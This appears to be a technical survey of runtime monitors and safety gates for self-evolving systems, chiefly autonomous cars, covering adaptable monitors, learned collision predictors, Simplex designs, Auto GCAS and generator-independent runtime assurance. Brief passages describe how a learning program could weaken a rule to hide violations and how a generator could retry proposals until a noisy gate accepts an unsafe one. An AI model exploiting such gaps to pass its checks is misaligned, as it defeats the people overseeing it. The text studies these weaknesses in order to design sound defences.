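In *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, Carwehl and colleagues (2023) show how to change a monitor's requirement without restarting the monitor. Their example is a body-sensor network that watches a patient's vital signs. In each cycle, a hub requests data, and the thermometer and then the pulse sensor must reply, with a time limit of two seconds. The monitor is an observer automaton with five states:

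- *closed*: no cycle is under way;
- *open*: a cycle is under way and no reply is due;
- *waiting 1*: the thermometer's reply is due;
- *waiting 2*: the pulse sensor's reply is due;
- *error*: the network has violated the requirement.

A doctor might add a glucose sensor just after the thermometer has replied. A restarted monitor would begin in *closed* and stay there until a new cycle started, so it would not detect a pulse sensor failure in the meantime. Carwehl and colleagues instead add a *waiting 3* state for the glucose sensor and leave the monitor in *waiting 2*. The monitor keeps its record that the thermometer has replied and checks the rest of the current cycle against the new requirement.

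The software that manages requirements must not rewrite the monitor's automaton while the monitor is moving between states. It therefore puts an "adaptation event" in the same queue as the sensor events. When the monitor reaches this event, it has processed every earlier event under the old requirement and is at rest, which is the quiescence that Kramer and Magee required before replacing a component. The software then rewrites the automaton, replaces its timers and checks whether the new rules already require a change of state.

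Carwehl and colleagues define five such changes, which they call property adaptation patterns:

- Change a time limit.
- Replace one event with another.
- Add a reply to the end of the chain.
- Remove a reply. If the monitor was waiting for it, the monitor moves on to the next.
- Split an ordered chain into separate requirements, so that the replies may come in any order. Replies that have already arrived still count.

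On an Arduino Mega, a small controller with 8 kilobytes of working memory, an adaptation took 1.01 milliseconds on average over ten runs of 3,000 changes each, against 5.11 milliseconds for deleting the observer and deploying a new one. Speed is a minor advantage, since a car at 30 m/s travels 12 centimetres in the roughly 4 milliseconds saved. Keeping the monitor's place in the cycle matters more, because a restart can leave the rest of the cycle unchecked, and that may last seconds.

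The monitor also gave the right verdict on all 180 test traces, but its requirement did not change during those tests. Carwehl and colleagues say they could not validate its correctness under changing requirements because there is no ground truth to compare it with. The evidence for correctness in that case is the design of the patterns and a demonstration of five successive changes.

A person still decides the new requirement. Carwehl and colleagues consider full automation difficult and possibly undesirable. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) illustrates why with a hospital rule that staff must respond to a low-oxygen alert within a certain time. After a staffing change, responses start arriving late. The monitor reports violations, but it cannot determine whether the rule is out of date or care has worsened. A learning program allowed to rewrite the rule could make the violations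 disappear by weakening it.

### Duties that began under the old requirement

Suppose the follower must brake within 0.5 seconds of a request. An update raises the limit to 0.8 seconds 0.4 seconds after a request, and the brakes engage 0.7 seconds after that same request. In Carwehl and colleagues' method, the new limit replaces the old one inside the running observer, so there is no violation. Under Lanotte's rule, each obligation keeps the version of the requirement under which it arose, so the 0.5-second limit still applies and the follower has violated it.

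Lanotte's rule is safer for duties of this kind because without it, an update could erase a violation by loosening the limit just in time. It does not suit the distance rule, which applies to the current gap and must change as soon as the slower planner takes control.

*Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) sets another standard, that every verdict after a change must be the same as if the monitor had been checking the new requirement from the beginning. This is possible only if the monitor has stored enough information. For example, a public registry might have to notify people within 30 days of certain actions until a new law shortens the limit to 15 days. This switch always works, because the monitor already tracks the time since each action. A change from 15 days to 30 can fail, because a monitor that stops counting at 15 days cannot distinguish a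 delay of 20 days from one of 40.

Hublet and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide, for any two requirements in their logic, whether a switch is always possible. The difficulty depends on how the logic treats time. Without time limits, the problem is PSPACE-complete, like the automaton comparison in model checking. With time limits and continuous time, the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Engineers could run such a check in advance for changes they foresee, but it is poorly suited to a requirement proposed during a drive. The distance limit is an easy case because checking the current gap needs no history.

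An update may also change the events a monitor observes. If a new planner sends "decelerate" where the old one sent "brake", a monitor that starts its clock at "brake" will never start it, so it will never report a late response. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) proposes using observed behaviour to infer which new events correspond to old ones. It treats these matches as candidates, which is sensible because a wrong match would leave the monitor checking the wrong event.

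### A monitor that learns from its own errors

Some monitors have no written requirement to revise. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train a neural network to predict collisions from signals inside the driving software. Separate parts of the network process the objects the car has detected, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and its control commands. The network combines the results over the last ten frames and produces a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. The monitor gives a warning if the score reaches a threshold.

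Cheng and colleagues tested this on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They used two kinds of scenario: a motorway where other cars cut in and brake suddenly, and an intersection with crossing and turning traffic.

To improve the monitor, a second program searches for simulated drives in which it is wrong. The monitor's error on a drive x with n frames is

f(x) = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − yᵢ|

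where sᵢ is the risk score for frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a collision follows within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Missed collisions and false alarms both increase f. The program picks an earlier drive at random and then tries either a small variation on it or a scenario from anywhere in the permitted range. The probability of a small variation lies between 15 and 85 per cent and increases with

V = ½(μ + 2σ)(1 − D)

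where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on similar drives, and D measures how thoroughly the search has covered them already. It therefore concentrates on areas where the monitor does badly or inconsistently, but moves on as they fill up. After every ten new drives, the program retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

The table shows recall, the percentage of dangerous frames in which the monitor gave a warning. Cheng and colleagues set the thresholds to give false alarms in 5 per cent of safe frames.

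| Scenario | Best existing monitor | EvoEye before evolution | EvoEye after random extra drives | EvoEye after evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 31.8 | 47.0 | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| Intersection | 52.5 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 77.6 |

Before it evolved, the monitor already beat the best existing ones by 15.2 and 23.8 percentage points because of its network design and its use of signals from the whole driving system. Evolution added 6.9 points on the motorway and 1.3 at the intersection. Random extra drives would have added 4.2 of the 6.9 points on the motorway, but they made the monitor slightly worse at the intersection.

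Even the 6.9 points are uncertain, because recall had a standard deviation of 8.3 points when Cheng and colleagues trained the original motorway monitor three times. The better evidence for the search comes from dangerous scenarios that the original monitor had missed. On the motorway scenarios of this kind, they report that the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of warnings that are correct), rose from 36.5 to 52.1 per cent. Some improvement is expected, since almost any retrained monitor will look better on cases chosen because its predecessor failed. But monitors retrained with other search methods reached at most 42.4 per cent on the same cases.

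All of this evolution takes place in simulation. The car would carry a monitor with fixed parameters, so EvoEye belongs to the long loop. Cheng and colleagues leave safe on-road adaptation to future work. The finished monitor takes 6.26 milliseconds to make a prediction on an ordinary processor, well within the driving system's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

### What a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means for a driver

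The 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to every safe frame. If the monitor makes one prediction per control cycle, it makes 10 to 20 a second, or 36,000 to 72,000 an hour, so an hour of safe driving would bring 1,800 to 3,600 false warnings. The warnings would come in clusters because neighbouring frames are similar, but they would still take up three minutes of every hour. Most drivers would soon ignore them, and a car that braked hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it.

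Correct warnings would also be very hard to pick out. In the motorway tests, 23.5 per cent of the evolved monitor's warning frames were correct, but a quarter of those test drives ended in a collision. If a real car had one dangerous three-second spell in 1,000 hours, a monitor with the same false-alarm and detection rates would produce 50 hours of false warnings and less than two seconds of correct ones.

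Stricter settings reduce false alarms but miss more collisions. A target false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce 36 seconds of false warnings an hour, and the evolved monitor's recall on the motorway falls to 22 per cent at that setting. Another option is to require several warnings in a row. Before evolution, at the 5 per cent setting, the monitor detected 81.3 per cent of the motorway collisions when one warning was enough and 34.7 per cent when ten in a row were required.

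Short warning times are a further limit. When Cheng and colleagues required three warnings in a row, the original monitor's successful warnings on the motorway came an average of 2.31 seconds before the collision, but the follower needs five seconds to brake from 30 m/s to a standstill. At its present accuracy, EvoEye seems better suited to choosing recordings for engineers to study, or to making the car keep a slightly larger gap, than to triggering emergency braking.

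### When an update changes what is normal

Anomaly detectors learn what a system normally does and report departures from it. An update can change what is normal. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (Weiß, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in an automated parking service for four small vehicles. The detectors monitored the processor and memory use of the seven server programs behind the service, not the driving. A learned agent chose which of seven detectors to apply to each program.

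The agent reached an F1 score of 0.69, while no single detector applied to everything exceeded 0.11. The score fell to 0.52 after the researchers installed a real software update. Retraining raised it to 0.65 on the new behaviour and left it at 0.69 on the old. Each batch of retraining data contained 60 per cent new examples and 40 per cent old ones to prevent forgetting.

The system ran three statistical tests for the shift and raised an alarm only when all three detected it. That took about ten minutes, during which a car at 30 m/s would travel 18 kilometres. The updater can avoid this delay for a planned update by notifying the monitor. Statistical tests are more useful for changes that nobody announces, such as a gradual increase in workload.

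Detecting a shift does not show whether the new behaviour is acceptable. If an update makes a car's planner slower, a detector that retrains on the new data may learn to treat the delay as normal. Weiß and colleagues therefore let a human operator confirm or correct the alarms and decide when to retrain. Their software treats every alarm as false unless the operator confirms it. This is meant to reduce needless alarms, and may do so if the operator is attentive, but an operator too busy to confirm real faults would train the detector to ignore them. The experiment could not test this because the researchers simulated the operator's feedback using the correct answers.

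### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor's verdict is evidence about a car only if the monitor works. Changing the monitor can invalidate the evidence that it works, so the changed monitor needs a check. If that check can also change, it needs its own check, and so on. The regress stops only at something that stays fixed, or at a judgement that people accept without further checking.

One approach is to let the monitors change but keep the verifier that checks them fixed. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to generate monitor programs from short specifications. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that tries to prove that each generated program always gives the same outputs as its specification. The verifier has found errors in Copilot, including a sign function that returned 1 instead of 0 when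 given zero. Monitors verified this way have flown on NASA drones, where they warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal.

The verifier depends on things that Scott and colleagues trust without proof, such as the compiler Clang. It also doesn't establish that a specification states the right requirement. One of their monitors checks whether aircraft are far enough apart. It takes the minimum distances as inputs, so the proof covers any values. A car's monitor could work the same way, and its minimum distance could change from 39.1 to 51.6 metres without a new proof. However, the proof would also hold if somebody entered a wrong value, such as 5 metres.

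Lanotte puts part of the requirement in the core. An untrusted AI program may propose revisions, but it cannot remove the situations that the designers said must trigger a response, or the response they asked for. A revision can still hide failures by adding easy cases. Suppose a car must respond in time in at least 90 per cent of cases, but does so in only 40 of 100 cases where the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If a revision adds 1,900 cases of gentle slowing and the car handles all of them, the overall rate rises to 97 per cent, though the car still fails in 60 of the 100 dangerous cases.

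Lanotte addresses this by requiring enough evidence for the protected cases separately as well as for the total, using data gathered after the program has made its proposal. The method also limits the chance of ever accepting an unsupported revision, much as Wu and colleagues' risk budget does for changes to a system. The guarantee applies to the cases already observed, and extending it to future driving requires also assuming that conditions stay stable. So far the experiments have used only synthetic data.

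Any fixed core also depends on its inputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the events that the monitor reads. Even a fixed distance rule can therefore give wrong verdicts after an update if a self-updating network measures the distance. Measuring it with a radar that no update can alter would remove that risk.

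Human approval covers what the proofs leave out, such as whether 51.6 metres is the right limit. It works for rare decisions, such as Carwehl and colleagues' changes of requirement, but people cannot review every update to a model that adjusts its weights between sensor frames, or thousands of warnings an hour. People also make mistakes, and neither Carwehl and colleagues nor Weiß and colleagues measured how often their operators would approve a bad change.

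Offline validation, as in EvoEye, means freezing each new monitor and testing it before it enters service. This allows large changes to a learned model, but the reliability of the validation depends on the tests. EvoEye's motorway test set contained 25 collisions. Even a monitor that detected all 25 could miss as many as one collision in nine, at 95 per cent confidence. The validation can also become outdated while the monitor stays frozen, because the monitored system may change. In Weiß and colleagues' experiment, an update to the parking service rather than to the detector caused the drop from 0.69 to 0.52.

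For the car on the motorway, combining these approaches is more convincing than using any one alone. People can approve the distance rule, a fixed verifier can check the code that implements it, and a learned collision predictor can run alongside once it has passed its offline tests. The predictor should be able to increase the required gap but never reduce it below the rule's limit. A bad update to the predictor could then slow the car needlessly, which has its own risks, but could not weaken the distance rule.

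## Placing a fixed check around a changing component

Engineers can apply the distance rule to the planner as well as to the collision predictor by placing a gate between the planner and the actuators (in a car, the accelerator, brakes and steering). The gate lets through only permitted actions, and a fallback takes over when the planner proposes anything else. (Scrivens's gate checks proposed changes to a system rather than its actions.) If the gate is sound, the planner can change daily, or between sensor frames, without anyone having to verify the new version.

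### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, the standard design of this kind, began as a way to upgrade industrial control software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose researchers had found a way to improve the product. The line manager opposed it because the last attempt to change the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

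Running three computers and following the majority is a common protection against computer faults, but it doesn't make upgrades safer. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex avoids the paradox by pairing a main controller, which may be complex, learned and unverified, with a simple, verified fallback. A switching rule, also verified, decides which of them controls the machine. The system therefore keeps the safety of the fallback and gains the features of the main controller (Crenshaw, 2008). Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

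*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, but a verified wrapper prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. The wrapper then checks that the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

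A car's gate cannot check a command this way because there is usually no test for whether "accelerate gently" is the correct command. In Sha's solution, the gate lets a command through if the fallback could still recover from the resulting state. This is stricter than requiring that no collision has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but is already outside the safe set.

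Suppose the follower's fallback is to brake at 6 m/s², and the gate checks the planner's proposal every tenth of a second. Both cars are driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres when a faulty new planner starts accelerating at 2 m/s². As the follower speeds up, it needs a larger gap. After 0.4 seconds it would need 43.7 metres and have 44.8, but after 0.5 seconds it would need 44.83 and have only 44.75. The gate therefore lets the first four commands through and blocks the fifth. This calculation doesn't depend on how the planner works or why it is accelerating.

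The switching rule must also specify when the planner may take over again. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched designs, which return control as soon as the system is inside the safe set, from latched ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Latching is better for a planner that keeps making the same mistake, because it prevents the rapid switching that can make a system unstable.

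Sha lists three things to verify in such a design: that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. These requirements apply to the computer as well as the control rule. For example, a new planner stuck in a loop could use all the processor time and leave none for braking. The 1995 design can prevent this by giving the fallback higher processor priority. Recovery itself may also need a time limit, which existing backup controllers do not consider, according to *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026).

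Simplex replaces the main controller's command, whereas control barrier functions and shields can restrict it more gently. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The gate permits only actions that satisfy a condition such as dh/dt ≥ −κh, where κ is a positive constant, and executes the one closest to the proposed action. For the follower, h could be the gap minus the required distance. With κ at 0.5 per second, a margin of 6 metres may shrink by at most 3 m/s and a margin of 1 metre by at most 0.5 m/s, so the car slows gradually instead of braking hard late. A shield works similarly in systems with a finite number of states, ruling out any action after which a violation could become unavoidable. The methods overlap, and Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, a related kind of proof, to find the states from which a Simplex fallback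 can recover. All of them need a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that their guarantees are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model.

### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

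The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, has a similar design, with a human pilot as the main controller. The fallback is a single manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), the system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, based on its mass, configuration and available thrust. It also scans a digital map of the ground ahead to build a profile of the highest point at each distance. The recovery starts when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches this profile.

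Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor was shouting "recover" over the radio for the third time when Auto GCAS took control and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, has published different counts of the aircraft and pilots saved. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports that the system had saved 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. The laboratory's undated fact page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. It also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flying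 an intact aircraft into the ground, a type of accident that causes three quarters of F-16 fatalities. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

These counts include successes but omit unnecessary interventions. They are still good evidence that a gate can work without a model of the controller it overrides, because the controller here is a pilot, whom nobody can verify. But the ground is easier to guard against than traffic, because it doesn't move and engineers can map it in advance.

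### When can the component behind the gate be replaced?

In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ask when engineers can replace the component behind a gate, which they call the generator, without redoing the safety argument. The generator can be anything that proposes actions, such as a learned driving policy or a language model.

The paper's first result is that a common type of gate does not allow such replacement. This gate tests each proposed action separately, with a limited chance of error. Suppose every available action is unsafe, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the gate tests each one using a different noisy measurement. The generator proposes actions until the gate accepts one. The chance that the gate rejects ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, so the chance that it lets an unsafe action through is 40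 per cent. After 50 tries it is 92 per cent. In general, the chance after k tries with an error rate of α is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. The table also shows the two extremes.

| Tries | Same error on every try | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

This can happen even when the generator isn't adversarial. Many planners generate several candidates and try another if the gate rejects the first. On the motorway, a planner might propose moving into a space that is too short, then vary the timing or angle slightly until the gate accepts a version.

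If designers knew that the planner would never make more than ten tries, they could keep the total chance of an error at or below 5 per cent by reducing the error rate per try to 0.5 per cent. But the next version of the planner might make a thousand tries, so the safety argument would again depend on the planner, which the gate was supposed to prevent.

Wan and colleagues solve this by certifying a whole set of actions at once. Before considering any proposal, the gate uses its own measurements to work out which actions it will permit. It now makes an error if this set contains at least one unsafe action. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, then 95 per cent of the time the generator cannot find an unsafe action in the set, however many times it tries. The worst-case risk is exactly 5 per cent, because a generator that knew the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained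 one. Any gate that limits the risk of unsafe actions for every possible generator must therefore limit the chance of this error.

Suppose the follower's radar measures a gap of 42 metres and is accurate to within 2 metres. The true gap is then at least 40 metres, so the gate can permit holding a speed of 30 m/s, which requires 39.1 metres. If the radar is accurate only to within 3 metres, the true gap could be 39 metres, and the gate has to leave "hold speed" out of the permitted set. A less accurate sensor therefore makes this gate more cautious but not less safe. The gate checks every proposal against the same measurement, so making another proposal does not create another chance of error.

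### The bound and its assumptions

For a drive with a fixed number of decisions, Wan and colleagues prove that

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σ εₜ + η

where

- Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the gate's estimate during the drive;
- εₜ is the chance that, at decision t, the gate permits an action that is not safe for every state in its estimate;
- η is the chance that the evidence from design time, including the evidence about the fallback, turns out to be wrong.

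Suppose Γ is 1 in 10,000 and η is 1 in 100,000. At ten decisions a second, an hour's drive involves 36,000 decisions. Even if each εₜ is only one in a million, they add up to 3.6 per cent, far more than the other two terms. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the gate calculate its set by a fixed procedure with no random sampling. If engineers prove that the procedure never permits an unsafe action, every εₜ is zero and the total statistical risk is 0.011 per cent, all of it from estimating the state.

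The bound depends on these assumptions:

- **No bypass.** The machine executes a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise engages the fallback. The generator has no other way to reach the actuators and cannot enlarge the set. A rule that waives the check when the planner reports high confidence would break this assumption, because a bad planner could always report high confidence.
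- **A design-time certificate.** As long as the gate has made no error, the permitted actions and the fallback together keep the system safe. The chance that this is false is at most η, whichever generator is running.
- **A limit on the risk at each step.** In the basic version of the theorem, the chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe action at decision t is at most ᾱₜ, whatever has happened before and whichever generator is running. The bound is then Σ ᾱₜ + η. The version with Γ replaces this with a single limit on estimation errors over the whole drive, plus the limits εₜ.

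There is also a technical condition about measurability, which holds automatically if the number of possible actions is finite.

Under these assumptions, engineers can replace the generator at any time, even during a drive or with a hostile one. The bound stays the same because none of its terms refers to the generator. A bad planner makes the car use its fallback more often, but the probability of a violation stays within the bound.

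The limits must hold for every generator, but Wan and colleagues point out that error limits calibrated on one system's usual journeys do not automatically carry over to others. Suppose engineers measure the radar's errors while version 12 of the planner is driving and find them within 2 metres 99.99 per cent of the time. Version 13 might follow lorries more often, or drive closer to crash barriers that reflect the radar signal, so the errors could be larger. Limits based on the physics of the sensor can carry over, provided the physical assumptions hold however the car drives.

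They also warn against combining separate confidence intervals. If a gate estimates 13 quantities with independent errors, and each interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time, all 13 do so at once only 51 per cent of the time.

### What a gate cannot find out

A gate that sees the world through imperfect sensors faces another limit. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the two states look similar to the sensors. Wan and colleagues prove that

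ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

where ᾱ is the gate's allowed chance of error in the unsafe state, β is the chance that it blocks the action in the safe state, and δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two states. If δ is 0, the measurements are equally likely in both states. If δ is 1, the measurements always distinguish them.

For example, the follower can safely hold 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres on a dry road, but needs 55.1 metres on a wet one. Suppose the gate may wrongly permit holding speed on the wet road at most 1 per cent of the time.

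| How well the sensors distinguish wet from dry (δ) | Smallest share of dry-road cases in which the gate must block the action (β) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0% |

The gate permits the action at most 1 per cent of the time on the wet road. Its decision depends only on what it measures, so switching to the dry road can raise that share by at most δ. If δ is 0.2, the gate can permit the action at most 21 per cent of the time on the dry road, so it must block it at least 79 per cent of the time. Raising the 21 per cent limit requires a better road sensor, which increases δ, rather than a better algorithm.

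The follower can still drive safely when it is unsure about the road if it takes an action that is safe in both states, such as dropping back to 56 metres. Designers may also be able to rule out one of the states in advance, for example by allowing the car to operate only on dry days. If no action is safe in both states, the fallback has to take over. But the fallback also needs a certificate that covers both states, and braking at 6 m/s² does not have one if the road may be wet.

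### When the change reaches what the gate relies on

So far only the planner has changed. A self-evolving car might also update the network that interprets its sensors, its model of its own braking, or the fallback. Its brakes and tyres also wear. Each of these changes can undermine a different part of the bound.

| What changes | Affected term | Example on the motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors or the network that interprets them | Γ | The gate estimates the gap at 40 to 44 metres when it is really 37 |
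| Brakes or tyres | η | Guaranteed braking falls from 6 to 5 m/s², so the follower needs 55.1 metres instead of 39.1 |
| Vehicle model | η | The model leaves out a trailer that lengthens the braking distance |
| Fallback | η | The new fallback responds in 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5, so the follower needs 51.6 metres |
| The gate's own calculation | εₜ | An update changes the rule for choosing permitted actions |

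Wan and colleagues' guarantee does not cover these changes. They state that engineers can replace the generator without a new safety argument only if the state estimate, the calculation of the permitted set and the fallback are "untouched". Their theory does not include a method for obtaining the vehicle model or the design-time certificate. As a next step, they suggest adding estimates of the model's errors. The guarantee also covers only a single gate. A car with one gate for its brakes and another for its steering would need a new analysis, because what one gate should permit may depend on what the other does.

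These conditions exclude much of what a self-evolving car might do. The theorem would cover EvoPSF's changes to its planning if a separate gate checked the result. Like a monitor, the gate would have to measure the gap without relying on EvoPSF's own detections.

Some gates can adapt to physical changes. Auto GCAS, for instance, recalculates its recovery path for the aircraft's current mass and thrust. Hobbs and colleagues note that when the machine changes, a gate that simulates the recovery during operation needs only new parameters, whereas one that relies on a safe set calculated in advance needs a new set. However, simulated predictions become more sensitive to noise the further ahead they extend. The new parameters also have to be accurate. If the car's own learning program estimates its braking at 7 m/s² when it is really 5, the gate will permit gaps that are too short.

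The fallback may be able to change too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. In designs of this kind, the gate permits a new command only if it has found a complete recovery plan that would still work afterwards. If the fallback then produces no valid new plan, the car carries out the last one that passed. A learned fallback can therefore propose the plans, but the gate still needs a correct vehicle model to check them.

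Perception is harder to deal with. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests that engineers need not verify a whole system again after updating a learned component if they can show that the component still meets the same contracts, meaning its stated assumptions and its guarantees to the rest of the system. A contract for the follower might require the reported gap to be within 2 metres of the true gap. This leaves less to verify, but engineers still have to show that the updated network meets the contract in conditions that its tests did not include.

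Auto GCAS also checks the systems it depends on, and does not start a recovery if one of them has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which could otherwise cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the ground. A car could similarly refuse updates to its perception or braking model until they pass a separate check, while leaving its planner free to change behind the fixed check.

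### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A simple gate that uses none of the learned system's detections may be too cautious to be useful. For example, the safety layer in Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars, uses laser measurements and a geometric method that is guaranteed to detect obstacles above a minimum height that depends on their distance. If the learned system misses such an obstacle, the safety layer stops the car. But the safety layer has no lane information, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

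The learned system usually locates the lanes correctly. However, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using learned outputs that nobody can verify. Otherwise, a fault in the learned system could disable the protection against that same fault.

Bansal and colleagues work out when an exception is safe. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can spread to another. The safety layer protects against errors in the learned obstacle detector. Whether it may use another learned function depends on where that function lies:

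- It may use a function with no path to or from the obstacle detector. In their design, lane detection is such a function.
- It may not use a function that feeds into the obstacle detector, such as one that prepares the camera images. A single fault there could make both the detector and the safety layer miss the same car.
- Functions that depend on the obstacle detector's output remain an open case, because using them would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

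If only the obstacle detector fails, the new design guarantees that the car is as safe as it would be with Perception Simplex. If lane detection fails as well, neither design guarantees safety, but the new one is riskier. If both functions fail and every fault has a 50 per cent chance of spreading along each arrow, the chance of unsafe behaviour is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with the new design and 75 per cent with no safety layer.

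In simulation, Bansal and colleagues made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle that was either in the car's own lane or near it in the next lane. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane | Obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 collisions | 10 completed routes |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, no completed routes | No collisions, 1 completed route |
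| Synergistic Simplex, using lane detection | No collisions, no completed routes | No collisions, 7 completed routes |

The new design completed more routes because it usually just released the accelerator when the obstacle was in the next lane, while Perception Simplex made an emergency stop. Its successful runs took an average of 15.1 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. The increase in completed routes is large, but it was shown only in one kind of scene, with no traffic, clear weather, working sensors and correct lane detection. Both designs also assume that obstacles are stationary. Bansal and colleagues say that the guarantee extends to vehicles moving away from the car, but on a motorway a vehicle ahead can get closer when it brakes.

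The condition that lane detection be independent needs particular care in a self-evolving car. The experiment used a single neural network to produce both lane and obstacle information. If the two outputs share layers, one update to those layers could make both worse at once, even though neither output feeds into the other. Engineers would therefore have to check independence again after every change to the network. Using separate networks would make independence much easier to defend.

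When the safety layer rejects an action, it can also tell the planner about the obstacle and ask for another plan. In a separate simulator with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Giving the planner a second try defeated the gate in Wan and colleagues' example, but it is harmless here because Bansal and colleagues assume that the check never accepts an unsafe action. If the check wrongly accepted 5 per cent of unsafe actions, a second independent unsafe proposal would raise the chance of accepting one to almost 10 per cent.

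### Caution, and the danger of stopping

The obvious objection to gates is that they interfere too much. The designers of Auto GCAS took this seriously enough to rank preventing collisions last among their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find an acceptable limit, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. On this basis, the designers counted a recovery as a nuisance only if it started 1.5 seconds or more before the last possible moment.

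How cautious a check should be depends on how much harm a needless intervention does compared with a missed one. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the aircraft system Auto GCAS with lift doors, which can reopen needlessly many times without much harm but must not close on a person. A car on a motorway is more like the aircraft, because needless hard braking endangers the people behind it.

Gates can become less cautious without becoming less safe. A better sensor narrows the range of states the gate has to allow for, a more exact calculation enlarges the safe set, and lane information helps identify which obstacles matter. Lowering a threshold also reduces interventions, but it increases the risk. The objection is therefore strong against crude gates such as Perception Simplex but weaker against gates in general.

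The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that Auto GCAS does nothing if it can't determine that a recovery would help. This is reasonable when the main controller is a trained pilot who is normally competent. A self-evolving car may not have this option, because if its planner has just rewritten itself, doing nothing means relying on software that nobody has verified. Wan and colleagues' gate instead engages the fallback when it cannot certify any action.

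The gate is safe only if its fallback is safe. Stopping on a motorway can cause a collision from behind, yet many designs for cars assume that stopping is safe. Suppose the follower's gate avoids a crash in front by braking from 30 m/s to a stop at 6 m/s², and another driver is 30 metres behind at the same initial speed. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the two cars collide after about four seconds with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

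The car is still in danger after it stops. If a thousand vehicles approach it from behind in an hour, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing to avoid it, the chance of a collision in that hour is about 10 per cent. If the gate stopped the car only because it could not certify the planner's next action, continuing slowly might have been much safer.

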